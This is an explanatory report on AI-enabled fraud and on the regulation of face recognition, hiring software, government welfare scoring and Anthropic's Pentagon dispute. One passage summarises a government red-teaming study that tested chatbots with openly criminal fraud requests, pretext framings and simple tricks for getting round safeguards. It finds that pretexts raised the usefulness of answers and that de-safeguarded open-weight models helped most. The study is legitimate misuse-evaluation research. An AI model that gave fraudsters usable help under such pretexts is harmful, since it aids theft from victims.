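Many impersonation scams end with the victim making a bank transfer. Banks have traditionally had a good argument for refusing a refund, because they followed the customer's instructions. Since 7 October 2024, UK banks have had to refund consumers, very small businesses and small charities whom a fraudster has tricked into making a transfer, up to £85,000 per claim and normally within five working days. The victim's bank pays the refund and recovers half of it from the bank that received the money. It can deduct up to £100 from the refund, and it can refuse a customer who was grossly negligent or took part in the fraud, but neither the deduction nor the negligence exception applies to vulnerable customers.

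Making the receiving bank pay half of the refund was the larger change. Fraudsters collect money through "mule" accounts, which they open under false names or borrow from other people. Under the earlier voluntary code, the sending bank paid most of the refunds, so the bank that had opened the mule account lost little by being careless. The receiving bank now owes £5,000 when a victim sends £10,000 to a mule account.

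If a check always stops a scam, a bank saves money by checking a payment when *c* < *s* × *p* × *L*, where *c* is the cost of the check, *s* is the bank's share of the loss, *p* is the fraction of checked payments that are scams, and *L* is the average loss per scam. Suppose one flagged payment in 200 is a scam and the average loss is £2,000, so the expected loss is £10 per flagged payment. A bank that bears none of that loss has no financial reason to spend £4 on phoning the customer. If two banks split the loss equally, either would avoid £5 of expected losses by checking, so the £4 call is worth making but a £7 check is not, even though it would prevent £10 of losses in total. Splitting the loss therefore gives both banks a reason to act, but a weaker one than full liability would.

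The Payment Systems Regulator, which wrote the rule for most of these transfers, reported that banks had returned 86% of the money lost in eligible cases during the first three months. This helped victims, but it doesn't show that there were fewer scams, since the criminal keeps the money whether or not the bank reimburses the victim. UK Finance, the banks' trade body, counted 20% fewer scams of this type in 2024 than in 2023, but total losses fell by only 2%, and the rule was in force for less than three months of that year.

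Since October 2024 British banks have been able to hold a payment for up to four working days if they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud, which will delay some honest customers' house deposits and payments to builders. Critics feared that people would take less care if they expected a refund, which is why the refund rule has a deduction and an exception for gross negligence. The rule doesn't apply to transfers abroad, or to money that a victim moves to their own account at a cryptocurrency exchange and then sends to the fraudster.

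### Calling back

Companies can protect themselves without waiting for a bank or phone carrier to act. In early 2024 an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, an engineering firm, paid about $25 million to fraudsters after a video meeting in which the chief financial officer and other colleagues were all fakes. The standard defence is to end the call and ring the person back on a number from the company's own directory. This works even if the cloned voice is perfect, because the fraudster controls only the call they made. Many firms also require a second employee to approve large payments or any change to a supplier's bank details.

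A personal question can also expose an impersonator. Later in 2024, a Ferrari executive became suspicious of a caller who sounded like his chief executive. He asked which book the chief executive had recommended to him a few days earlier, and the caller hung up. Such cases show how the defence works but not how often it works, because firms rarely publicise their losses or near misses.

Calling back can fail if the criminal has taken over the real person's phone number, which is known as SIM swapping. This appears to be much rarer than impersonation, as the FBI received 971 complaints about SIM swapping in 2025, compared with 24,768 about business email compromise. The main drawback of calling back is the time it takes. A firm also has to apply the procedure to its real chief executive, who may dislike being checked.

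### What voice-cloning companies can check

A voice-cloning company can act earlier by checking whether the speaker has agreed. The weakest check is a box the user ticks. A stronger one requires the speaker to read out a statement of consent, which the software compares with the voice to be cloned. Companies can also close the accounts of people who misuse the service and block a list of well-known voices, as ElevenLabs began to do for some politicians after the New Hampshire calls.

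Tests have found that these protections are patchy. In 2024 the Center for Countering Digital Hate tried to make six popular tools produce false statements in the voices of eight politicians, and got a convincing result in 193 of 240 attempts. Consumer Reports, an American product-testing organisation, examined six voice-cloning services in 2025. Four, including ElevenLabs, had no technical way to ensure that the speaker had consented, and relied on the user's word.

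Blocking famous voices might have prevented the fake Biden recording, at least on ElevenLabs, but no company can list every grandchild whose voice a fraudster might imitate. Requiring a spoken statement from the voice's owner protects private people better, but it also shuts out some of those who most need cloning, such as a patient who can no longer speak and wants to rebuild their voice from old recordings. A fraudster who fails the check can also turn to a less strict service or run a downloadable voice model without any checks.

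### Testing chatbots on fraud

Fraudsters also need scripts, false identities and information about their targets, which a chatbot could supply. In *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios*, Mai, Gausen and colleagues (2026) at the UK government's AI Security Institute measured how much useful help language models give. They worked with police and policy experts on three crimes: romance scams, identity theft and the impersonation of a chief executive. They divided each crime into six stages, from planning to expansion. For each stage, they wrote one request that stated the criminal purpose openly and another that sought the same information under a pretext, such as research for a security presentation.

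The team ran 20,088 evaluations on 14 models, varying the supposed criminal's skill, the model's settings and some simple tricks for getting round safeguards. Another AI model graded each answer from 1 to 6 on two scales. The first measured whether the answer contained material a fraudster could use, where 1 was a refusal, 2 was generic information and 4 was material ready for immediate use. The second compared the answer with what experts thought an ordinary web search would turn up.

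On the first scale, 88.5% of answers scored 1 or 2, and only 5.6% scored 4 or more. On the second, 67.5% were no better than a web search. The pretext raised the average score for usable material by 0.86 points, while the simple tricks made almost no difference. The type of model mattered most. Two of the 14 were open-weight models retrained to remove their safeguards, and 22.5% of their answers scored 4 or more.

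Under the pretext, one of those two models, a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 small enough to run on a home computer, had the highest average score for usable material, 3.26. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a far stronger model, had the lowest, 1.45. Mai and colleagues found no clear tendency for larger or newer models to help more. A threshold based on size or general ability would therefore have poorly predicted which of these models helped criminals, whereas safety training made a large difference. Ability may still matter within a given model, since models that reason before answering helped more when they reasoned for longer.

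The study understates what a determined criminal could get from AI models, because it used only simple tricks. It also leaves out voices, images and video, which are used in much of the reported AI fraud. Its newest models date from 2025, and it tested them as advisers, so it cannot show what today's AI agents could do if a criminal had them run the whole fraud.

### Ten thousand frauds a day

That prospect underlies an objection to relying on use-based measures. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, the American policy researcher Ball (2025) imagines AI agents committing 10,000 successful frauds in a day. The police would have to respond to each one at taxpayers' expense, while the model's developer might face no consequences. Ball accepts that prosecution should remain the main way to deal with crimes involving AI, but argues that developers should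 also have to prevent some of the harm because they can do it more efficiently.

The objection is strong against prosecution, because no court system could handle 10,000 cases like Kramer's a day. Kramer used a false number, asked the magician to delete their emails and kept quiet for weeks, accepting responsibility in public only on 26 February 2024, three days after the magician had told the press. A jury did not reach a verdict until 17 months after the calls.

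This argument is weaker against measures at a chokepoint, because a carrier or bank doesn't need a separate investigation for every fraud. The FCC's threat to Lingo put all of the carrier's traffic at risk. Under the UK rule, banks owe more with every successful scam. If Ball's 10,000 frauds a day took £2,000 each from British bank customers, the banks would owe about £20 million a day and would have a strong reason to automate their own defences. In workshops reported in *How Generative AI Empowers Attackers and Defenders* (Kelley, Rousso-Schindler and colleagues, 2026), 43 specialists in online safety expected much the same sequence, with attackers pulling ahead at first and defenders then using AI to catch up. This is informed opinion, and nobody yet knows how long attackers would stay ahead or how much money they would steal in the meantime.

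Chokepoints protect people only from fraud that has to pass through them. In 2025 the FBI received 181,565 complaints that involved cryptocurrency, eight times as many as mentioned AI. Once a victim has sent cryptocurrency, no bank can reverse the payment. Ball's case for duties on developers is better for this kind of fraud, though such duties would do little about models that criminals run on their own computers. A refund duty on cryptocurrency exchanges would cover some of these losses, since many victims have to buy the currency from a company before sending it.

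## Face recognition in shops and automated hiring

Companies can harm people with AI they bought for an ordinary purpose, such as catching shoplifters or sorting job applications. Neither use needed a frontier model when American authorities acted in 2023. The FTC took the pharmacy chain Rite Aid to court over face recognition in its shops, and New York City began requiring employers to test their hiring software for bias and publish the results.

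### How Rite Aid matched faces

Rite Aid used face recognition from October 2012 to July 2020, according to the law firm Manatt's *FTC Bans Rite Aid From Using AI Facial Recognition*. In its complaint, the FTC (2023) alleged that staff built a watchlist of people they suspected of theft or other crimes, using pictures from security cameras, mobile phones and sometimes driving licences. Rite Aid trained its security employees to "push for as many enrollments as possible", and the list grew to at least tens of thousands of people.

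Cameras photographed customers as they came in. The software compared each face with the faces on the list and scored how likely two pictures were to show the same person. If the score passed a threshold that Rite Aid had chosen with its supplier, employees received an alert on their phones with both pictures and an instruction. For most people on the list, the instruction was to approach the person, ask them to leave and call the police if they refused. The alerts generally left out the score, so employees couldn't tell a strong match from a weak one.

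Many of the pictures on the list were blurry, badly lit or taken from an angle, and a poor picture can resemble many people. Rite Aid staff in the Bronx uploaded one in May 2020 that had set off more than 1,000 alerts by July, over 99% of them in or near Los Angeles. Employees recorded the outcome of fewer than 3% of those alerts, entering "Bad Match" each time, but Rite Aid kept the picture on the list.

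The company could not calculate its error rate because staff recorded no outcome for about two-thirds of alerts between December 2019 and July 2020. It had not asked either supplier for accuracy tests before using their software. The first supplier's contract disclaimed all responsibility for misidentification.

### Why most alerts would be wrong

Even software that is right about nearly everyone can produce mostly false alerts when offenders are rare. Rite Aid's real rates are unknown, but suppose that one shopper in 10,000 is an offender on the list and that the software wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. Out of 10,000 shoppers, it will flag about 100 innocent people and at most one offender, so an employee who receives an alert has about a 1% chance of approaching the right person. Cutting the false-match rate to 0.1% would still leave about ten innocent people flagged for each offender.

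A longer list makes the problem worse. If *q* is the chance that the software confuses two different people in a single comparison, and *N* is the number of people on the list, an innocent shopper's chance of being flagged is 1 − (1 − *q*)^*N*, assuming that the comparisons are independent. This is roughly *N* × *q* when that product is small. With 10,000 people on the list, an error rate of one in a million gives the 1% in the example. With a list of 100 local suspects, the same software would flag about one innocent person per offender. Rite Aid could have used such a list without better AI. Instead it checked customers against suspects from across the country, and in those eight months its system generated more than 5,000 alerts in shops over 100 miles from the one that had listed the suspect.

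The errors probably affected some groups more than others. About 80% of Rite Aid's shops were in areas where white people were the largest group, but about 60% of the shops with face recognition were in areas where they were not. Alerts were also significantly more likely to have low scores, and so to be wrong, in areas where Black or Asian people were the largest group, and when the person on the list had a typically female name. This evidence is indirect because Rite Aid had not studied the race and sex of the people flagged, so it relies on neighbourhoods and names instead.

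Having a person check the match often didn't help. In one case, Rite Aid's software matched a Black woman to a picture that employees described as "a white lady with blonde hair". They called the police and asked her to leave before they noticed the mistake. In another, employees stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl after a false match. Rite Aid's training materials included little or nothing about the possibility that the software could be wrong.

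### An unfair practice

The FTC brought this case under the FTC Act, which forbids unfair practices in commerce, so it did not need a law about AI. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh. The agency counted public accusations, searches and lost access to medicines among the injuries. Customers could hardly avoid a system they didn't know about, and Rite Aid had told employees not to reveal it. The FTC argued that the company had failed to take reasonable precautions, and it did not have to prove that Rite Aid meant to harm anyone.

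In December 2023, Rite Aid agreed to settle without admitting or denying the allegations, and a judge approved the settlement two months later. The company said in a statement quoted by Supermarket News that it "fundamentally" disagreed with the face recognition allegations and that they concerned a pilot programme.

The FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024) bans Rite Aid from using face recognition in its shops or online for five years. The company had 45 days to delete customers' photos and videos, along with any data, models or algorithms derived from them, and to confirm this in a sworn statement. If the order hadn't covered models, Rite Aid could have deleted the photos and kept software trained on them. It also had to tell other companies that had received the material to delete their copies.

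The order set conditions for using face recognition after the ban. Rite Aid would have to test the system before using it and every year afterwards, in conditions like those in its shops, and check whether errors varied by race, sex or age. Every month it would have to remove pictures that had caused two or more false matches. It would also have to notify most people it put on the list, investigate complaints, and stop using the system if the company lacked sound scientific evidence that matches were likely to be accurate.

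The order was a thorough remedy, but it came more than three years after Rite Aid had stopped using face recognition. It got rid of the watchlist and prevented the company from quickly resuming the practice. Rite Aid closed its last shops in October 2025, so the later conditions will never be tested there. The order also doesn't bind the two suppliers or any other retailer.

The cost to legitimate business of restricting face recognition is hard to estimate. The technology may have prevented some thefts, but a company that doesn't record the outcomes of its alerts can't show how many.

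### How New York tests hiring software

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* applies to employers and employment agencies generally, rather than to one company. They may not screen candidates with an "automated employment decision tool" unless an independent auditor has tested the tool for bias within the past year and they have published a summary of the results. They must also tell candidates who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it. The penalty is up to $500 for a first violation and between $500 and $1,500 for each later one, and every day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation. The law took effect in July 2023, after two delays.

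The audit's main measure is the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the rate of the group with the highest rate. In an example from the city's rules, a tool puts forward 412 of 797 white applicants (51.7%) and 170 of 390 Black applicants (43.6%). White applicants have the highest rate, so the impact ratio for Black applicants is 43.6 ÷ 51.7, or 0.84. If a tool gives scores instead of selecting people, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median for all applicants.

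US regulators have long used the four-fifths rule as a rule of thumb. A ratio below 0.8 suggests possible discrimination and may lead to an investigation, but it does not prove that an employer broke the law. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so it allows an employer to publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool, although other discrimination laws still apply.

Ratios for small groups are unreliable. In the city's example, the tool selects 7 of 17 Native American women, which gives a ratio of 0.79 compared with white men. If it selected one more, the ratio would be 0.90. The rules therefore let auditors leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. This makes sense statistically, but the smallest minorities may never appear in an audit as a result.

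### 391 employers and 18 audits

*Null Compliance* (2024), a study led by researchers at Cornell University, looked for audits and notices published by 391 employers. In October and November 2023, 155 students searched for them as a job seeker might, spending up to half an hour on each employer. They found 18 audits and 13 notices. Of these, 14 audits and 12 notices came from the 267 employers that were advertising jobs in New York City at the time. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) cites a similarly low count of 19 published audits linked to the law in its first six months.

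The other employers did not necessarily break the law. The city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on it alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule other conclusions, including human ones. Two employers can therefore use identical software and have different duties. Each employer decides for itself whether it is covered, and 23 of the 26 that answered a follow-up survey said the law did not apply to them. The researchers use the term "null compliance" when an outsider cannot tell whether a missing audit means that the employer has no such tool, has an exempt one or is breaking the law. The students also didn't submit applications, so they would have missed any notice sent only to applicants.

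The audits that employers published seem too good to be representative. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios were below 0.8, the threshold set by the four-fifths rule. Yet auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fail that rule, and several said clients had paid for an audit and then not published it. Employers also used the 2% exemption to leave out a fifth of the ratios, mostly those for indigenous groups.

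Employers have a financial reason not to publish audit results. The researchers put the maximum penalty at $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year. A discrimination lawsuit can cost far more, and a published ratio of 0.7 would be useful evidence for the plaintiff. The law's main burden therefore falls on employers that publish their results, because they pay for an audit and take on a legal risk that competitors avoid by not publishing.

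City officials did little to change that calculation. They relied on complaints to enforce the law, but applicants can hardly complain about software they don't know an employer is using. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" and that 75% of the auditors' test calls did not reach the right place. The compliance guide *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the state auditors reviewed 32 companies and found 17 instances of potential non-compliance, whereas the department had found one. These instances are only potential non-compliance because a company without a published audit may have had no duty to publish one.

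### Time, staff and the wording of the law

The students searched only four months after the law took effect, when few firms had experience of such audits, so supporters of disclosure rules can fairly say that these results came early. But the problem remained at the time of the Comptroller's review, almost two and a half years after the law took effect. A count of audits also misses some of the law's effects. One employer told the researchers that it had stopped using these tools for jobs in New York, and the researchers think the law's most likely benefit is that it makes employers examine what their software does.

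The case for more enforcement staff is stronger, and New York is now testing it. *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, by Timko and Schmidt, reports that the department agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations. According to the law firm WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), the department has gained money, staff and a new research and analytics division. Sam Levine, its commissioner since early 2026, led the FTC's consumer-protection bureau when it brought the Rite Aid case.

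The Rite Aid case suggests that staff alone will not be enough. The FTC had Rite Aid's internal records, and its order named the company, the banned technology and a deadline for deletion. Rite Aid could not avoid the order by deciding that its software fell outside a definition. A New York inspector who finds no audit on an employer's website must first establish how much weight the employer's recruiters give to a score. The Cornell team proposes covering every tool that scores or ranks applicants, however the employer says it uses the result, and collecting all audits in one public place. Then an inspector who knew that an employer used such a tool could treat a missing audit as a violation.

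Each order like the one against Rite Aid requires a separate investigation, and that one took years to help anyone. A disclosure rule can cover thousands of employers at once, but only if they can't exempt themselves.

### Lawsuits over hiring software

Rejected applicants and regulators can also use older discrimination laws. In 2023 the tutoring company iTutorGroup agreed to pay $365,000 to settle a case brought by the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law. According to Consumer Reports' *New Research*, the EEOC had accused the company of using software to reject women over 55 and men over 60. Software can do this without AI, by comparing dates of birth with a cut-off. A New York bias audit would probably have missed such a rule, because these audits cover sex, race and ethnicity but not age.

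The case showed that the EEOC was willing to apply existing discrimination statutes to software, but it ended in a settlement, which does not bind other courts. *Pramana* (2026), a technical paper on checking the claims of AI agents, therefore goes too far when it describes the case as having established that those statutes cover AI hiring tools.

A larger case, *Mobley v. Workday*, concerns a company that supplies hiring software to many employers. In 2024 a federal judge in California allowed claims that Workday could be liable as the employers' agent, and in 2025 the judge let the age-discrimination claims proceed on behalf of a nationwide group of applicants. Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminates. The rulings matter because Local Law 144 imposes duties only on employers, although suppliers usually build the model and hold the data needed to examine it.

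Lawsuits have done more than the audit rule for people whom software has already rejected, because the rule pays them nothing and doesn't require an employer to fix a biased tool. There is too little evidence to say which has done more for everyone else. Few cases have produced a result, and applicants have to suspect the software before they sue. Published audits could give them reason to suspect it, but employers don't publish audits partly because they fear lawsuits. Legislators could encourage publication by protecting employers that publish from having their audits used against them in court, but this would take useful evidence away from applicants.

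### Colorado and the federal effort to override state laws

Colorado's 2024 AI Act took a broader approach. Like the EU's rules for high-risk uses, it would have put duties on both the developers and the deployers of AI that helps make important decisions about people, to prevent "algorithmic discrimination". The state repealed the Act on 14 May 2026, before those duties took effect, and replaced it with a law that applies from 1 January 2027, according to LawFuel's *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act* (2026). PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026) describes the new law as focusing less on the technology and more on its effects.

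xAI sued over Colorado's original AI Act in April, and the state's attorney general scheduled a hearing on draft rules under the new law for 26 October (Mills, 2026, *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*). Business groups asked him to reconsider the draft, saying it might conflict with existing laws and left them little time to prepare (Law360, *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*). Neither version of the law has yet imposed a duty on companies, more than two years after Colorado passed the first.

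The federal government has tried to stop states from regulating AI. President Trump warned them against it in December 2025, but six months later they were increasingly doing so, according to an Associated Press report in CT Mirror, *Trump tried to block state AI regulations. Some are forging ahead* (2026). The administration's July 2026 proposal against state AI laws singled out Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination, which the state had already repealed (Sequeira, *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*, 2026).

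A president's warning does not cancel a state law. Overriding state law (preemption) takes an act of Congress or a valid federal regulation, and courts decide whether the federal and state laws conflict. State duties were still taking effect in the autumn. Mills reports that since 1 October, employers in Connecticut have had to disclose in their legal notices of mass layoffs whether AI was involved. The requirement will have the same weakness as New York's if employers can decide for themselves what counts as involving AI.

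## Government use: welfare scoring, face recognition and limits set by suppliers

A job applicant rejected by one employer's software can try another employer, but people on welfare have no other welfare office to turn to, and people stopped by an immigration agent can't simply walk away. Because public bodies can compel people, their errors can take away someone's income or liberty. Public bodies also often write the rules for their own systems. The FTC could ban Rite Aid from using face recognition, but it has no such power over another federal agency.

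Restricting access to powerful models does little to prevent misuse by the state, because the state is usually an approved customer. Capability thresholds also fail to cover many harmful government systems, such as the Dutch systems that scored people on benefits, because their models are far too simple.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

From 2013, the Dutch tax authority used a self-learning model to score childcare benefit applications for risk of error or fraud. One input was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Officials reviewed the highest-scoring applications by hand, without any information about why they had scored highly.

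The model influenced whom officials looked at, but the officials and the rules they applied caused most of the harm. They stopped payments and demanded that parents repay the whole benefit, which could be tens of thousands of euros, over mistakes as small as a missing signature. They refused payment plans to parents they accused of intent or gross negligence. They also investigated whole groups of parents who used the same childminding agency, and needed no algorithm to do so. Officials wrongly pursued tens of thousands of parents, many of them from migrant families. A parliamentary inquiry called the affair an "unprecedented injustice" in December 2020, and the government resigned the following month. The data-protection authority later fined the tax authority €2.75 million for its use of applicants' nationality.

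Without the nationality input, the model might have flagged parents of different nationalities more evenly, but a parent with a missing signature would still have had to repay the full amount. A proportionate repayment rule would have protected parents however officials had identified them.

### Rotterdam's risk scores

Rotterdam began using machine learning in 2017 to help officials decide which welfare recipients to investigate for fraud. The model was trained on 12,707 earlier investigations, according to PS News (2023), and gave each of the city's roughly 30,000 recipients a risk score.

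Outsiders know this model unusually well because the city gave journalists its code and, as Global Voices' *Undertones* (2023) reports, accidentally included the training data. The model used hundreds of details about each person, including their address, mental health history and hobbies (Lighthouse Reports' *Inside a Fraud Prediction Algorithm*). It also used age, sex and marital status.

The investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports and the technology magazine WIRED reconstructed the system and found that it discriminated by ethnicity and gender. Being a woman or speaking little Dutch raised a person's score. Language can stand in for ethnicity even if a model has no field for it. The people ranked as high risk included Imane, a Moroccan-born mother of two whom the city has investigated repeatedly.

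The training data are one likely source of such bias, because they covered only people whom officials had chosen to investigate. Suppose officials had investigated women mainly after tip-offs and men mainly at random. The records would then show more violations per investigation among women, even if both groups broke the rules equally often. A model trained on those records would give women higher scores.

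The scores may not have been much use for finding fraud either. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher quoted by Lighthouse Reports (2023), called the system essentially "random guessing". If she is right, the city could have picked people at random about as well, without collecting anyone's mental health history.

The model influenced whom officials chose to investigate, but the officials decided what to do about the results, including whether to cut benefits. Rotterdam paused the model in 2021, after government-backed external auditors found that people could not tell whether it had flagged them and that some of the data risked biased results. The journalists published their findings in March 2023, more than a year after the audit had led the city to stop using the model.

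### Amsterdam's attempt at a fair model

Amsterdam tried to learn from these failures. According to the Dutch newspaper Trouw, the city wanted to avoid both secrecy and bias against vulnerable groups. Its model, Smart Check, scored new welfare applications using only 15 data points, according to the Dutch government's public Algorithm Register. An employee checked each application it flagged. The city also consulted experts, tested for bias and asked people the system would affect for feedback, according to an account republished by 1619 Education.

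Testing still revealed bias, so Amsterdam revised the model by reweighting its training data, making some past cases count for more and others for less. The Digital Speaker's *Amsterdam’s AI Welfare Dream Just Became a Nightmare*, a commentator's newsletter, reports that the first version wrongly singled out migrants and men, while the revised one was biased against Dutch nationals and women. Some of this bias, including that against women, appeared only when the city piloted the model on real applications, and the city then scrapped it (Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's 'Responsible' Algorithm* (2025)). Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and Trouw, which obtained several versions of the model, report that the city found it neither fair nor effective in the pilot.

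Reweighting can balance a model's errors on old cases, but new applicants may differ from the old ones. Fairness also has several meanings, which can conflict. Suppose 200 of 1,000 applicants in one group have a problem worth investigating, compared with 100 of 1,000 in another. A model catches half of the problems in each group and wrongly flags 10% of everyone else, so applicants without problems face the same risk in either group. In the first group, it flags 100 applicants with problems and 80 without, so 56% of its flags are correct. In the second, it flags 50 with problems and 90 without, so only 36% are correct, and officials who trust the flags equally will treat the second group worse. When the underlying rates differ, no imperfect model can equalise all of these measures, so a city has to choose which kind of unfairness to accept.

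Amsterdam spent a great deal of time and money on a model it never adopted, but the pilot served its purpose because the city measured the results on real people and then dropped the model. The city's caseworkers may also be biased, which is harder to measure because their reasons are not written in code.

### US rules for high-impact AI

The main US rules for federal agencies' use of AI are in memorandum M-25-21, which the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued on 3 April 2025. It replaced the Biden-era rules that The Leadership Conference had backed. The strictest duties apply to "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on people's rights or safety. These duties depend on how the AI is used rather than how capable it is, so they cover a simple scoring model that helps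 decide who gets a benefit but not a frontier model that drafts press releases.

Before using a high-impact system, an agency must test it and write an impact assessment. It must then monitor the system, train its operators, ensure that a human can intervene, and give people a way to appeal. It must also seek feedback from users and the public. Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document that they were following these practices, and they must stop any high-impact use that does not comply.

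An agency's chief AI officer can waive one of these requirements for a particular system after deciding in writing that following it would increase overall risk or create an unacceptable impediment to critical operations. The agency must report the waiver to OMB and publish a summary, but it doesn't need approval from an independent body. The rules also exclude national security systems. A person harmed by a breach generally can't sue under an internal memorandum and must show that the agency also violated a law or constitutional right.

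Agencies publish yearly inventories of their AI systems, which let outsiders see some of their AI use. The Department of Homeland Security's 2025 inventory, published in January 2026, listed Mobile Fortify, a face recognition app used by immigration agents, as high-impact and already deployed. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) had not finished the app's impact assessment, which the rules call for before deployment. The compliance deadline was still about two months away, so the entry can't show whether ICE met it.

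### Face recognition in immigration enforcement

Mobile Fortify lets an agent photograph someone with a phone and search for their face in several government databases. Gurmu, Opoti and Mohamed (2026) report in *Black Migrants Bear Brunt of ICE's Facial Recognition Push* that agents used it during a large operation in Minnesota in early 2026. They argue that the harm of such technology is uneven and often escapes scrutiny. They cite a City of Minneapolis estimate of 4,000 arrests, but that figure covers the whole operation and doesn't show how many arrests followed a scan or how many scans were wrong.

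ICE plans to extend face recognition to local police. Cox (2026), in *ICE’s Plan to Let Cops Around the Country Scan Faces*, reported that more than a thousand agencies could get an app that checks a person's immigration status. According to Raw Story's *Unearthed docs show ICE plans to arm police with 'flawed' facial recognition* (2026), the plan covers more than 1,200 local police departments in 32 states, and the app searches a database of 250 million entries.

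Searching a larger database produces more false matches, as happened with Rite Aid's watchlist. If the software confused two different people once in every million comparisons, a search of 250 million entries would produce about 250 false candidates. Limiting false matches to one in every 100 searches would require an error rate of about one in 25 billion comparisons. ICE can set a stricter threshold for a match, but the app will then miss more people who are in the database.

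Accurate matches can also do harm. In July 2026 three people who had observed immigration enforcement sued the Department of Homeland Security. They say it illegally recorded them and then revoked their membership of its trusted-traveller programmes, which speed up border checks (Raw Story, *Trump DHS accused of scanning peaceful protesters' faces*, 2026). The court has yet to test these claims. Records from a case in Maine show that ICE's data can feed into border screening and so affect later travel (Kimery, *ICE observer lawsuit shows how Palantir records can feed border screening, analytics*, 2026).

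If the observers' account is right, the government identified the right people and punished them for something lawful, so better accuracy tests would not have protected them. M-25-21's requirements deal mostly with systems that make mistakes. An impact assessment could also cover the system's purpose, but the agency that wants to use the system writes the assessment.

### Anthropic's two limits on the Pentagon

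A supplier can also try to restrict what a government does with its AI. US defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest account of how that arrangement broke down.

Anthropic's terms for military users were looser than its public ones, and allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. They prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and the mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two prohibitions. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing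 law was not written to address.

On 24 February 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree to supply Claude without the restrictions. He said that otherwise he would name the company a supply-chain risk, which would shut it out of defence work, or use the Defense Production Act to force it to comply. He was threatening to treat Anthropic either as a danger to national security or as essential to it. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth said that no military contractor could do any business with it.

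The formal designation followed on 3 March. It was the first applied to an American company, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026). The four-page memo justifying it came from Emil Michael, the official who had been negotiating with Anthropic. The day after the designation, he emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close here".

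### Two rulings under two laws

The Pentagon had relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. The narrower law covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. On 27 August the California court ruled that Anthropic did not fit this definition. It also held that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism and had denied the company a chance to respond beforehand. Hegseth had said that no less drastic measure was available, but the judge found no sign that he had considered one.

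The broader law is the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, upheld Claude's exclusion under that law by two votes to one on 25 September. The majority held that the law covers anyone who may "manipulate" a product to deny its function, whatever their motive (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026)). Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the law was aimed at deceptive acts, not at a contractor that openly enforces its terms. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label.

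The rulings are compatible on the two statutes, which have different definitions, and the appeals court said it had "no quarrel" with the California court's reading of the narrower one. They conflict on free speech. The California judge found that the government had punished Anthropic for its criticism, while the appeals majority found that it had acted because the company refused a contract term. Some evidence supports each explanation. Hegseth's ultimatum was about the contract term, but in his public order he accused Anthropic of "arrogance and betrayal" and went far beyond choosing another supplier.

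On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse predicted that it would probably agree to do so (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026)). Until the court rules otherwise, the Pentagon can bar Claude from its own work and from work that contractors do for it. Other agencies may still use Claude, much as they could after interim rulings in April, according to MeriTalk. CCIA, a trade association that supported Anthropic in court, warns of more uncertainty for all contractors (*D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026)).

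### What contract terms can do

Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing its two limits. It could not read the Pentagon's prompts, or alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon had it. This helped Anthropic in California, because it undercut Michael's claim that the company might disable Claude in the middle of an operation. But it also meant Anthropic would have struggled to find out whether the Pentagon had broken the terms. Even asking was risky, since one of the reasons Michael gave for distrusting the company was that an executive had asked a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation, although Amodei had confirmed that Anthropic did not object to that use.

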